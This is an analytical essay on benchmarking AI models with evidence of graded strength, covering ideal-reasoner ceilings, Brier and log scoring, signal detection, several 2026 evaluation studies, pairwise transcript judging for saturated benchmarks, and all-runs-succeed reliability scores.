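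### The ideal reasoner as the yardstick

Much of the uncertainty in the dots task comes from the limits of the observer's vision. But written evidence can itself be inconclusive, and then even the most skilled reader will remain uncertain.

Suppose a question has two equally likely answers, and each clue points to the right one 75% of the time, independently of the others. An ideal reasoner uses all the information in the item correctly but knows nothing else. With one clue, it follows the clue and is right 75% of the time. With three, it follows the majority. All three clues are right 42.2% of the time (0.75³), and exactly two are right another 42.2% of the time (3 × 0.75² × 0.25), so the ideal reasoner is right 84% of the time. With five clues, it is right 90% of the time.

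A score of 75% on the one-clue items can therefore reflect perfect reasoning, while 80% on the three-clue items falls short of what the evidence allows. The ideal reasoner's accuracy is the true ceiling at each level. Wrong answer keys also lower a test's ceiling, but here the designer has lowered it on purpose and knows its exact value.

A model that scores well above this ceiling probably had information from outside the evidence, such as leaked answers or a pattern in where the designer put the right ones. For example, a model that scored 80% on 1,000 one-clue items would be 3.7 standard errors above the ideal reasoner.

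The number of clues is only a rough guide to the strength of an item. Three clues all agree 44% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 27 and a probability of 96%. Otherwise they split two against one, and two opposing clues cancel out, which leaves the strength of a single clue, with a ratio of 3 and a probability of 75%. Five clues that split three against two are also only as strong as one. The designer should therefore grade each item by the total weight of its clues.

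Weak evidence also favours the wrong answer more often than people might expect. Turing showed that when many small clues add up to a normally distributed total, its standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of its average. If the evidence favours the truth by 9 decibans on average, the standard deviation is also about 9, so roughly 15% of items favour the wrong answer. On those items, the ideal reasoner answers incorrectly, while a model that misreads the evidence may answer correctly.

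To remove this element of luck, the tester can count how often the model chooses the better-supported answer, whether or not that answer turns out to be true. The ideal reasoner then scores 100% at every level, but so does any model that follows the majority of the clues, so the ceiling effect returns. An ideal reasoner also knows how confident to be, and counting these choices does not measure that.

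### Scoring stated probabilities

Suppose two models answer the one-clue items, and both always choose the answer that the clue supports. One gives that answer a probability of 100%, and the other gives it 75%. Their accuracy is the same, but only the second model's probability matches the strength of the evidence.

The Brier score can tell them apart. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. The expected scores are

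certain: 0.75 × 0² + 0.25 × 1² = 0.25

75%: 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.1875

More generally, if an answer has a probability q of being right and the model states a probability p,

expected Brier score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The model can't change q(1 − q), which depends only on the evidence. The other term is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so a model does best on average by stating the probability it really has. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The absolute difference between probability and outcome is not one. On the one-clue items, answering with certainty would give an average difference of 0.25, while honestly answering 75% would give 0.375. Since a lower score is better, this rule would reward false certainty.

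| Stated probability | Expected Brier score on a one-clue item |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.21 |
| 75% | 0.1875 |
| 90% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.25 |

By this measure, ignoring the clue and answering "50%" is as bad as treating it as conclusive. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. It penalises "90%" more than "60%" here, and its penalty for a wrong answer given with certainty is infinite. Two proper rules can therefore rank the same models differently, so a designer should choose one before seeing the results.

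Brier scores from different levels of evidence are not comparable, because even the ideal reasoner scores 0.1875 on items with one clue and 0.034 on items where three clues agree. A model that scores 0.10 when three clues agree has made larger errors than one that scores 0.19 with one clue. Subtracting the ideal reasoner's score at each level makes the scores comparable.

When the designer knows q, the tester can calculate (p − q)² without the outcomes, so one item is enough to show that "certain" is wrong. With only the outcomes, the tester needs about 46 one-clue items for the expected gap between the two models to reach 1.96 standard errors.

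The tester also has to decide where the probability comes from. Kumaran and colleagues list three common sources: the model's own statement of its confidence, how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, and the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer. These can disagree, so testers should state which source they used when they publish a score.

### An invented case of fraud

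Unlike the clues in these examples, most real evidence does not have a known reliability. In an invented case, a company uses an AI assistant to check payments to its suppliers. One supplier in 100 is part of a fraud by an employee, so the odds of fraud start at 1 to 99. Each version of the test item contains one of four signs, and the likelihood ratios are only illustrative.

| Sign | Likelihood ratio | Weight in decibans | Probability of fraud |
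|---|---|---|---|
| An odd invoice, for a round sum with no order number | 2 | 3 | 2% |
| The supplier has the same address as the employee who approves its invoices | 30 | 15 | 23% |
| Bank records show the supplier paying that employee | 1,000 | 30 | 91% |
| The employee's signed confession | 100,000 | 50 | 99.9% |

Few people would want the assistant to accuse anyone because of the unusual invoice, or to ignore the confession. The shared address is harder to judge. If missing a fraud is nine times as bad as making a false report, the assistant should report any case where the probability of fraud is above 10%, which includes this one. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold rises to 50%, and the assistant should not report it.

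The evidence alone therefore does not determine the right response. The company has to decide how bad each error is, within whatever the law requires, and the test item has to include that decision. Otherwise two models may estimate the same probability but act differently because they weigh the errors differently. The tester can avoid this problem by asking for a probability instead of an action, but then learns less about what the assistant would do.

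The likelihood ratios are also open to dispute. Good notes that most weights of evidence in a trial are very imprecise and suggests representing each as a bell curve on the logarithmic scale. Suppose experts put the likelihood ratio for the shared address between 10 and 100. The probability of fraud could then range from 9% to 50%. For the confession, a likelihood ratio between 10,000 and 1,000,000 gives a probability of 99.0% to 99.99%, so the disagreement hardly matters. Experts thus have the most trouble agreeing on the probability to grade models against when the evidence is of intermediate strength, which is also where models are most likely to differ.

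Records of past cases can narrow the range if they show how often honest and dishonest suppliers share an address with an employee. The designer can instead state how reliable each clue is, which makes the grading standard exact but the item less realistic.

The starting odds matter as much as the evidence. If only one supplier in 1,000 were fraudulent, the probability of fraud given the bank records would be 50% instead of 91%. Good raises the same problem in criminal trials, where a suspect's initial probability of guilt is much lower if the court starts from everyone in the world than if it starts from the residents of the village where the crime happened. A test item that omits the starting odds may have no single correct probability.

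A likelihood ratio also compares only two hypotheses. Good recommends that once the evidence clearly favors guilt over innocence, the court should consider other hypotheses, such as that someone framed the accused. Someone framing the accused might forge a confession, so an assistant that checks the signature before reporting may be reasoning better than one that reports at once.

### Discernment and caution

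Suppose a new version of the assistant reports fraud on weaker evidence than the old version did. It may have become better at telling fraud from honest business, or it may just need less evidence before it reports anything.

Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that each case produces some level of suspicion in the assistant. Fraudulent cases produce more suspicion on average than honest ones, but the two ranges overlap. The assistant reports every case above a cut-off, which researchers call the criterion. Discernment is the distance between the two averages, and caution is the height of the cut-off. If both ranges follow bell curves of equal width, the distance in standard deviations, written d′, is

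d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of fraudulent cases that the assistant reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest cases that it reports. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 7% becomes about −1.5.

| Assistant | Frauds reported | Honest cases reported | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 50% | 7% | 1.5 | 0.86 |
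| New version, less cautious | 84% | 31% | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| New version, more discerning | 84% | 7% | 2.5 | 0.96 |

The two new versions report the same share of frauds, so a test containing only frauds could not distinguish between them. The designer also needs honest cases with similar warning signs, such as a supplier who shares an address with an employee because both rent offices in the same building. The AUROC is then the chance that the assistant rates a random fraud as more suspicious than a random honest case. If the assistant states a probability for each case, the tester can estimate the AUROC without choosing a cut-off.

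Not all theories of perception interpret false alarms in this way. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, a study of vision in mice, describes a rival, high-threshold theory, which treats false alarms as random guesses and corrects the hit rate for them:

corrected hit rate = 1 − (1 − hit rate)/(1 − false-alarm rate)

This gives 46% for the old version of the assistant and 77% for the less cautious one, which looks like an improvement, although there is none according to signal detection theory. A tester can check which theory fits by changing only the stated penalties for the two errors. If signal detection theory is right, hits and false alarms will rise or fall together while d′ stays about the same. In the study of mice, estimates based on signal detection theory did not depend on the animals' bias.

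Yes-or-no questions are especially prone to this confusion. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) asked models whether an image contained a pattern, and set the threshold at the contrast where the models answered "yes" half the time. The fitted curve starts at zero, so it does not account for false alarms. The estimated thresholds changed with the wording of the question, possibly because some wordings made the models readier to say "yes" without helping them detect the pattern.

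When the subject has to choose between two directions, the curve showing the share of choices for one direction becomes steeper with better discernment and moves sideways with bias. Feng and colleagues created a bias by giving the monkeys twice as much juice for a correct answer in one direction. Both monkeys' curves moved towards that direction by more than the ideal amount, but because of the excess, one monkey missed less than 1% of the reward it could have earned and the other less than 2%. Some bias was correct, since a monkey that can't see any common motion should choose the direction with the larger reward.

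Higher stakes may also change discernment. Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, applies the same curve to lenders, doctors and judges, whose decisions reflect both what they value and how well they have understood the evidence. In Zhang's model, understanding takes effort, and people put in more effort when more depends on the decision, which makes the curve steeper. If AI models respond similarly, a test that raised both the stakes and the strength of the evidence could not show which one changed the answers.

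## What experiments with graded evidence have found

Two models that tie on conclusive evidence can differ widely on weaker evidence, as the invented models A and B did. In 2026, four groups of researchers varied the evidence they gave to real models. One group used questions that nearly every model could answer when given the evidence.

### Regulations with and without the source text

MexRegQA is a set of 192 questions about financial regulation, nearly all of it Mexican, on matters such as reporting deadlines and monetary thresholds. A search program looks for relevant passages in official texts, and the model answers from whatever the program finds. In *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA*, Hu, Wang and Zhou (2026) had AI agents check whether the passages contained the answers. The program had found passages for 135 questions and nothing for another 56. Of the 135 questions,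 98 had passages with every fact the answer needed, 13 had passages with only some of the facts, 22 had passages with none, and 2 were faulty.

Eleven models answered the questions. Ten of them also answered the 98 fully supported questions again with the passages removed.

| Model | 98 questions, full evidence | Same 98, no evidence | 56 other questions, no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98 | 65 (different setup) | 50 |
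| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98 | 22 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 33 | 38 |
| Kimi K3 | 98 | 36 | 34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97 | 28 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | 98 | 29 | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97 | 31 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 98 | 26 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97 | 24 | 29 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 98 | 24 | 25 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95 | 16 | 19 |

With full evidence, seven models had perfect scores, and none differed significantly from Qwen3.6 27B, Hu and colleagues' reference model. Without the passages, the ten models that used the same setup answered only 16% to 37% of the same questions correctly, so they needed the evidence for most of the questions. Removing the passages also revealed differences between models that had tied. Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 5 both had perfect scores with the passages, but without them Kimi K3 answered 36 questions correctly and Sonnet 5 answered only 22.

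Questions without evidence separate the models on this saturated test, but they measure what the models remember. Hu and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how well each model recalls public regulations. Willingness to guess also matters. The prompt for the 98 questions without passages let models decline to answer, while the prompt for the other 56 told them always to answer. Sonnet 5 came second on the 56 questions and second to last on the 98. When Hu and colleagues tried both prompts on the 56 questions, Sonnet 5's score changed by only 10.7 points, so the two sets of questions must also differ. Ten of the 56 concern international or foreign rules, such as US reporting thresholds, which most models knew better than the Mexican ones.

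The 13 questions with partial evidence come closer to a graded test. When they were added to the other 98 questions, one model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored significantly lower than Qwen3.6 27B (p = 0.031, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). On the 13 questions alone, Llama got 7 right and Qwen got 12. But a fully correct answer required a fact missing from the passages, so a model that kept to the text would lose the point. Llama also declined to answer more often than any other model when the evidence was incomplete or missing, so its lower score may partly reflect caution that a user would want.

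Hu and colleagues used an AI system to classify nine models' answers to the 35 questions with partial or missing evidence. The models claimed in 38% of the answers that the passages supported something they did not contain, and declined to answer in only 9%. Nobody has checked these labels by hand, but they describe a difference between models that accuracy alone does not measure.

The check of the passages may also have made the ceiling look firmer than it is. The agents could see which answers two of the models had got wrong, which may have encouraged them to mark the evidence as missing wherever those models failed. The scoring also has no valid human check. A co-author rated 40 answers, but Hu and colleagues withdrew the result because the returned file contained ratings for questions the co-author had skipped.

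Incomplete evidence can also create a misleading lead. Among the 135 questions for which the program had found passages, Claude Fable 5 solved 12 that Qwen3.6 27B missed, and Qwen solved one that Fable missed. On the 98 with full evidence, the two models were tied. Fable's lead came mostly from its greater knowledge, so treating the 135 questions as a reading test would have wrongly suggested that it read better.

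### EDB-Bio and incomplete biological evidence

Testing how models weigh evidence requires evidence that is informative but doesn't settle the question. EDB-Bio uses real experimental results for this. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) drew EDB-Bio's hypotheses from three databases. The hypotheses concern whether a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity in a type of cancer cell, whether cancer cells need a particular gene to grow, and whether a genetic variant influences a trait. EDB-Bio has 96,000 hypotheses for training models and another 6,000 for testing them.

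Each hypothesis comes with up to 16 results from related experiments. The model gives the probability that another experiment, whose result is withheld, will support the hypothesis. In one example, the hypothesis is that a cancer cell line called MERO25 needs the gene DIS3L. Researchers test this by disabling the gene and measuring growth on a scale where 0 means no effect and −1 means an effect as lethal as losing a typical essential gene. A score of −0.5 or lower counts as support. The evidence includes scores of −0.25 and −0.45 for the same gene in two other lines of the same type of cancer. Neither score counts as support, though −0.45 is close. The withheld result, from MERO25 itself, did not support the hypothesis.

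Igoe and colleagues graded the evidence in two ways. Biologists ranked the kinds of result by relevance, from close matches, such as the same gene in similar cells, to unrelated measurements. The team also split the hypotheses into roughly equal groups with rich, moderate and poor evidence. In the drug data, a hypothesis has rich evidence if at least four related results are statistically significant, moderate evidence if one to three are, and poor evidence if none are.

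The table gives averages over the three subjects. Half of the hypotheses are true. Lower Brier scores are better, and answering "50%" every time scores 0.25. The AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random true hypothesis above a random false one. The last column gives the Brier score after a statistical correction of the probabilities.

| Model | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score after correction |
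|---|---|---|---|
| Always "50%" | 0.500 | 0.250 | – |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 0.704 | 0.297 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.737 | 0.288 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.752 | 0.277 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0, stating a probability directly | 0.773 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Ibis0, classifier version | 0.820 | 0.177 | 0.171 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 put about three in four pairs of hypotheses in the right order, well above chance. Their stated probabilities were much less useful. Both models' Brier scores were significantly worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get, with 95% intervals of 0.279 to 0.296 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.269 to 0.285 for Opus 5. Igoe and colleagues say only that the scores are not significantly better than a constant forecast.

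### Why the probabilities were too low

The models usually gave hypotheses too low a probability. They may have started from a low probability that would be reasonable for the original databases, where only about 9% of the drug measurements are significant and cells depend on the gene in 9.7% of the gene tests. Igoe and colleagues selected hypotheses so that half would be true, but they did not mention this in the standard prompt. For evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, the correct answer is about 50% if the starting probability is 9%, and 91% if it is 50%.

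The results for the three subjects fit this explanation. Both frontier models had Brier scores of about 0.34 on the drug data. On the genetic variants, which come from a catalogue of published and mostly positive findings, Opus 5 scored 0.202 and beat the constant forecast. But the starting odds can't be the whole explanation, because telling the models to start from 50% improved their probabilities only modestly and made their rankings worse.

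The correction in the last column stretches and shifts each model's probabilities to fit known outcomes but barely changes their order. Igoe and colleagues fitted it on half the hypotheses in each subject and applied it to the other half. It brought both frontier models' error well below 0.25, so most of their excess error came from the scale of their probabilities. The correction needs past outcomes from the same field, which a user with a new kind of question would not have.

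### Whether EDB-Bio separates the strongest models

EDB-Bio is far from its ceiling, but its overall scores hardly separate the two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. Their intervals overlap on both the AUROC and the Brier score. Comparing the models hypothesis by hypothesis would be more precise, since both judged the same 6,000.

The two models did differ on genetic variants, where Opus 5 had an AUROC of 0.765 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 0.706, with intervals that do not overlap. Opus 5 still led after the correction. It may have weighed the evidence better, or it may have remembered more of the published findings. Some models predicted these associations better than chance before seeing any evidence, so memory is a plausible explanation for the lead, as it was with the Mexican regulations.

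A test of consistency separated the models more clearly. Igoe and colleagues took a result that supported a hypothesis and made a mirror image with the effect reversed. They showed a model each result alone and then both together. The change in belief from the pair should equal the sum of the two separate changes. GPT-5.6 Sol missed this sum by 0.26 decibans on average (95% interval 0.01 to 0.75), and Opus 5 by 1.55 (1.27 to 1.85). A model that ignored all evidence would score perfectly on this test, but that doesn't explain Sol's smaller error, because Opus 5 changed its beliefs less than any other model when it saw the full sets of evidence. The test also doesn't require knowing the true answer, so it is useful for questions that experts can't settle.

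The published tables do not give separate scores for rich, moderate and poor evidence, so readers can't use them to plot the models' performance against the strength of the evidence (a psychometric function). Igoe and colleagues did test the models on 768 of the hypotheses with every number of results from 0 to 16. After all 16, Opus 5 had moved towards the truth by 1.4 decibans on average, the classifier version of Ibis0 by 3.7, and Qwen3 without reasoning by 4.4. Starting from even odds, a shift of 1.4 decibans brings the probability to 58%, and 4.4 brings it to 73%. Opus 5's average shift was little more than one deciban, which Good thought was the smallest change people could perceive.

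Larger changes are not necessarily better, since Qwen3 without reasoning also had the worst Brier score. Igoe and colleagues checked whether the changes were the right size by comparing them with the outcomes. If a model raises its odds on a set of hypotheses by 5 decibans after seeing a result, the actual odds that those hypotheses are true should be higher by the same factor. For Qwen3 without reasoning, the outcomes justified only 13% of the average change, so its changes were about eight times as large as they should have been. The figure was 89% for the version of Ibis0 that states a probability directly and 41% for the classifier version. The frontier models fell between 13% and 89%. All the models overreacted by this measure, although random variation in the answers exaggerates the overreaction for every model except the classifier.

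The models also weighed relevance imperfectly. On the drug data, all of them gave too little weight to drugs that work the same way as the one in question, according to the biologists' ranking. Opus 5 relied heavily on summaries of a drug's effect across all genes, which give little information about any particular gene. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking may be partly wrong.

### The benchmark's best model

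Igoe and colleagues, who created EDB-Bio, also trained its best-scoring model, Ibis0. They trained a version of Qwen3-30B on the benchmark's 96,000 training hypotheses, using rewards based on the Brier score and a similar rule. The frontier models didn't have this training, so the comparison shows what training on this kind of data can add, but it doesn't show that Ibis0 is better at weighing evidence in general.

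Tests on unfamiliar subjects support this narrower reading. Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two of the three subjects and tested it on the third. Its Brier scores were 0.254 on drugs, 0.234 on gene dependency and 0.299 on genetic variants, compared with 0.206, 0.171 and 0.154 for the version trained on all three. The classifier trained on two subjects had learned a suitable scale for its probabilities but gained almost no ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones in the new subject.

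The training evidence also contained the answers to 0.6% of the test hypotheses on drugs, 10.1% of those on gene dependency and 53.2% of those on genetic variants. Removing these hypotheses changed the average Brier scores of the Ibis0 versions by at most 0.005, so the leak explains little of their lead.

Igoe and colleagues also used Ibis0 to choose which experiment's result to reveal next. The first result chosen by their best method reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits, compared with at most 0.062 bits when they asked a model to choose. However, they measured uncertainty with Ibis0's probabilities, which favours a method that chooses experiments to change those probabilities.

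### Patient risk under subtle and strong evidence

Real experimental results vary in many ways at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of their strength. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, varied the strength of the evidence directly. They used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator, and asked models for the risk that a patient would need one within 24 hours. For 4,545 points in these records, they kept the model's previous assessment fixed and added signs that the patient's breathing was getting worse or better. Each change came in a subtle, a moderate and a strong version.

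| Strength of the new evidence | Change in estimated risk, breathing worse | Change in estimated risk, breathing better |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16.4 points | −11.7 points |
| Moderate | +30.9 points | −18.7 points |
| Strong | +45.2 points | −25.6 points |

In 99.9% of the cases where breathing got worse and 97.6% of those where it got better, the estimate changed more with each increase in the strength of the evidence. Adding irrelevant information did not change the estimate, and repeating known information moved it by only 0.7 points on average.

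Yet the same model could barely predict which patients would need a ventilator, with an AUROC of 0.545 on the unaltered records, where 0.5 is chance. A model's estimates can therefore rise smoothly with stronger evidence even when it is poor at telling patients apart, and a graded test that only checked for that rise would have given this model a nearly perfect score.

Zeng and Zhang regard the larger response to bad news as a flaw. Part of the difference arises because good news lowers the estimate, and an estimate that is already low has little room to fall. When they divided each change by the room available, the response to good news became slightly larger for subtle evidence, but the response to bad news was still larger for moderate and strong evidence. But the larger response is an error only if worsening breathing predicts that a patient will need a ventilator no more strongly than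 improving breathing predicts that the patient will not. Doctors could check this against past patients' outcomes.

In another experiment, Zeng and Zhang kept the patient's current data fixed and changed only the earlier risk estimate that the model saw. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26 points. Some influence would be reasonable if the earlier estimate reflected information missing from the current data, but the researchers had made it up. A designer who presents evidence step by step should therefore expect a model's early answers to affect its later ones.

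The study gives little information about strong models. Zeng and Zhang appear to have run the graded test only on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They tested eight models on the unaltered records, but none was a frontier model, and the largest had 32 billion parameters. When seeing its own previous assessment changed a model's accuracy, the estimate got worse 53% to 60% of the time, depending on the model.

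### Evidence written by someone who knows the answer

Designers who write their own evidence can set its strength more freely, but they usually know the right answer. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, measured how much that knowledge matters. They took 40 questions from Manifold Markets, a website where people bet on future events. All 40 were settled after the models' training data ended. A language model wrote a four-level evidence ladder for each question: no information, neutral background, a short summary of facts, and further facts with analysis. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, then gave a probability at each level.

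Jenkins and Cardei made two versions of each ladder. The language model that wrote the first version knew how the question had been settled but was told not to reveal it, while the model that wrote the second did not know. Without information, the forecasters gave the true outcome an average probability of about 52%. At the top of the ladder, this rose to 69% when the writer knew the outcome but only to 57% when it did not. Withholding the outcome from the writer therefore removed about 72% of the apparent effect of the evidence.

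An earlier check of the informed writer's ladders found explicit signs of the outcome in only 1.67% of cases. But a writer who knows the answer can favour one side without stating anything forbidden, by choosing which facts to include and how firmly to put them. Jenkins and Cardei also suggest that the uninformed writer may have missed decisive facts that emerged late, so its evidence may have been weaker. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but under both, the strength of the evidence depended on what the writer knew.

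The change also affected the order of the models. GPT-5 mini's forecasts rose the most per level with the informed writer's ladders, but ranked fifth of seven with the uninformed writer's. Jenkins and Cardei found that, with the uninformed writer, the size of the rise no longer helped identify which models forecast best. Differences between questions accounted for 85% of the variation in the final scores, and differences between models for 0.5%. Forty questions were too few to rank seven models under these conditions.

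The rise per level also has a ceiling effect of its own. A probability can't exceed 100%, so a model that starts close to the truth has little room to improve. For a forecast that never falls along the four levels,

average rise per level ≤ 0.4 × (1 − starting probability of the true outcome)

A model that starts at 50% can rise by up to 20 points per level, but one that starts at 90% can rise by at most 4. Ranking models by their rise per level would therefore penalise those that started highest. Jenkins and Cardei recommend dividing the rise by the room available and taking the starting forecast into account.

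Another solution is to measure changes in decibans, as Igoe and colleagues do. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 should move a forecast from 50% to 91%, or from 90% to 98.9%. Those changes are 41 and 9 percentage points, but both are 10 decibans.

### The tests that are still missing

None of the four studies directly tested whether grading the evidence lets a saturated test distinguish between models again, and no other published study appears to have done so. Hu and colleagues came closest, because they started with tied models and then removed the evidence. But they had only two levels of evidence for the same questions, and at the lower level the models could rely only on memory. EDB-Bio was never saturated, Zeng and Zhang graded the evidence for only one small model, and the forecasting ladders did not separate the models once the writer no longer knew the outcomes.

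A direct test would use questions that several models answer almost perfectly and weaken the evidence for each one in steps. The questions could be about invented regulations or companies, so that no model could remember the answers. Writers who did not know the right answers would prepare the evidence, and the tester would score the models against the probability that the evidence justifies. If paired comparisons vary as much as Wang found, just 98 questions could reveal a gap of about 10 points between two models scoring near 50%. The seven best models in MexRegQA all scored the same on 98 questions with full evidence.

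The four studies measured answers and probabilities, but a safety tester may want to know when an assistant would report a fraud or refuse a request. There also appears to be no published behavioural safety test that varies the evidence of wrongdoing, or of a user's harmful intent, in measured steps from weak to conclusive. Such a test would need innocent cases at every step as well, to show whether a model can tell them from guilty ones or is just cautious.

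## Information left in items that every model solves

Writing harder items is expensive, and the best models may soon solve those too. A tester can instead try to get more information from items that models already solve. Two models that give the same correct answer may have reached it in different ways, and one may be more likely to get it right again.

### Estimating ability from correct transcripts

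A transcript is the full record of a model's attempt at an item, including its reasoning and tool use. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether transcripts of correct answers reveal how capable a model is. The researchers used existing benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity to simulate the situation of a tester who has just received a new group of models.

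1. They grouped models by the half-year of their release. Seven or eight models from one half-year served as references, whose abilities the tester knows, and eight from the next half-year were the targets.
2. They counted an item as solved if the three strongest reference models all answered it correctly.
3. They measured every model's ability on the remaining, harder items, using item response theory.
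4. They gave each prediction method up to 100 solved items, with only the transcripts of correct answers. The method then had to predict the targets' ability on the harder items.

The most successful method was pairwise judging. A language model reads two correct transcripts for the same item and chooses the one it thinks came from the more capable model. It sees each pair in both orders, in case it favours whichever transcript comes first. Comparisons between reference models show how strongly the judge's choices depend on ability, which the researchers call its sensitivity. Each reference then gives an estimate for the target:

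target's ability = reference's ability + (log-odds that the judge prefers the target ÷ sensitivity)

Suppose the sensitivity is 2 and the judge prefers the target to a reference of ability 1 in 73 of 100 comparisons. The log-odds are about 1, so the target's estimated ability is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. The final prediction averages the estimates from all references and benchmarks and moves the result slightly towards the references' average.

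The researchers also tried absolute scoring, in which the judge rates one transcript at a time from 1 to 10. Two other methods used no judge. One relied on numerical summaries of the text (embeddings), and the other on countable features such as length and the number of tool calls. The baseline assigned every target the references' average ability. The table gives the mean squared error for 16 targets from late 2025 and early 2026.

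| Method | All subjects | Coding | Cybersecurity | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.37 | 2.14 | 1.39 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Countable features | 0.86 | 0.70 | 1.57 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Absolute scoring | 1.01 | 1.41 | 1.48 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Embeddings | 1.01 | 1.69 | 1.29 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

Pairwise judging reduced the error 5.3-fold. No other method significantly beat the baseline overall in the main test, which also penalises unstable predictions. Embeddings and absolute scoring did have lower squared error than the baseline, but only by about a quarter.

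### How much a weak baseline can show

The baseline does not account for newer models usually being better. According to the study's published estimates, the models' average coding ability was −0.91 in early 2025, 0.31 in late 2025 and 1.33 in early 2026. The baseline therefore predicts 0.31 for every model from early 2026, and about 90% of its squared error comes from missing the general improvement.

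A forecast that assumed the previous gain would repeat would have predicted 1.52. On these estimates, that reduces the squared error from about 1.15 to 0.14 without using any transcripts. The same forecast does better than the baseline in science and cybersecurity, but worse in mathematics, where progress slowed. These errors aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the published estimates draw on all the items, not just the harder ones. Still, much of the 5.3-fold improvement may come from recognising that the new models are better than the old ones. The researchers did not compare pairwise judging with such a forecast.

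A tester with a saturated benchmark usually wants to compare models released at about the same time. For the coding models of early 2026, pairwise judging had a typical error of 0.33, about the same as the standard deviation of the models' published abilities. Beating the baseline therefore doesn't show that the judge can rank the new models.

### Limits of pairwise judging

Weaker models still failed many of the "solved" items. When the researchers kept only items that every reference and target model solved, the error of pairwise judging rose from 19% of the baseline's error to 49%. This figure was 19% in coding, 40% in cybersecurity, 81% in mathematics and 118% in science, where the judge did worse than the baseline. Science items often produce short transcripts, which can differ only a little. In coding and cybersecurity, models may reach the same correct result in very different ways.

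The method was also unreliable over time. The researchers repeated the test in science and mathematics for five half-years each, and pairwise judging failed to improve on the baseline in four of the ten cases. One of these failures was in mathematics in early 2025, when reasoning models arrived. The judge underestimated the five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units, with a mean squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for the three other models. Hiding the reasoning from the judge reduced the error only to 3.37. A judge calibrated on one type of model may miss a large advance by a new type.

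In one published example, two models correctly answered a question about the energy levels of a quantum system. The weaker model stated a standard result, while the stronger one, GLM-5.2, also derived it. The judge preferred GLM-5.2 in both orders and praised its rigour, but missed a mistake in the derivation. Absolute scoring gave both answers a 6. The judge chose the stronger model, but a developer could presumably train a weaker model to write similar derivations. The countable features, which included length, predicted ability much less well, so the judge isn't simply rewarding length.

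Developers of closed models often hide the reasoning, which can make the judge less accurate. Removing the reasoning from transcripts tripled or quadrupled the error in coding, cybersecurity and science. On coding, pairwise judging still beat the baseline for all six closed models the researchers tested without visible reasoning, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Pairwise judging aims to measure the same ability as the original benchmark, but indirectly. Judging each half-year's models costs $55 to $105, far less than writing a new test. But it needs recent reference models whose ability on harder items is known. For science models from early 2026, the squared error was 0.25 with references from late 2025 and 10.39 with references from 2023.

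### Requiring every run to succeed

A tester can also run each item several times and check whether the model solves it every time. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of AI customer-service agents, introduced a score that gives credit for an item only if all of several runs succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, all k runs succeed with probability pᵏ. With eight runs, a model that succeeds on 99% of single runs scores 92%, and one that succeeds on 95% scores 66%, so a gap of 4 points grows to 26.

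The wider gap does not make the comparison more precise by itself. Suppose two models with these success rates attempt 100 equally hard items.

| Score | Stronger model | Weaker model | Gap in points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one run | 99% | 95% | 4 | 1.7 |
| Average accuracy, eight runs | 99% | 95% | 4 | 4.7 |
| All eight runs succeed | 92% | 66% | 26 | 4.8 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from having eight times as many attempts. Requiring all eight to succeed increases the error nearly as much as it increases the gap.

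The stricter score does add information about how failures are distributed. A model that always fails the same 5 of 100 items and always solves the others scores 95% by both methods. A model with a 5% chance of failing each attempt has the same accuracy but solves an item eight times in a row only 66% of the time. Users can learn which tasks to avoid with the first model but have to check everything the second one does.

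Real models fall between these extremes. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o solved 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single run and 25% in all eight runs. If the tasks had been equally hard and the runs independent, it would have solved 2% in all eight.

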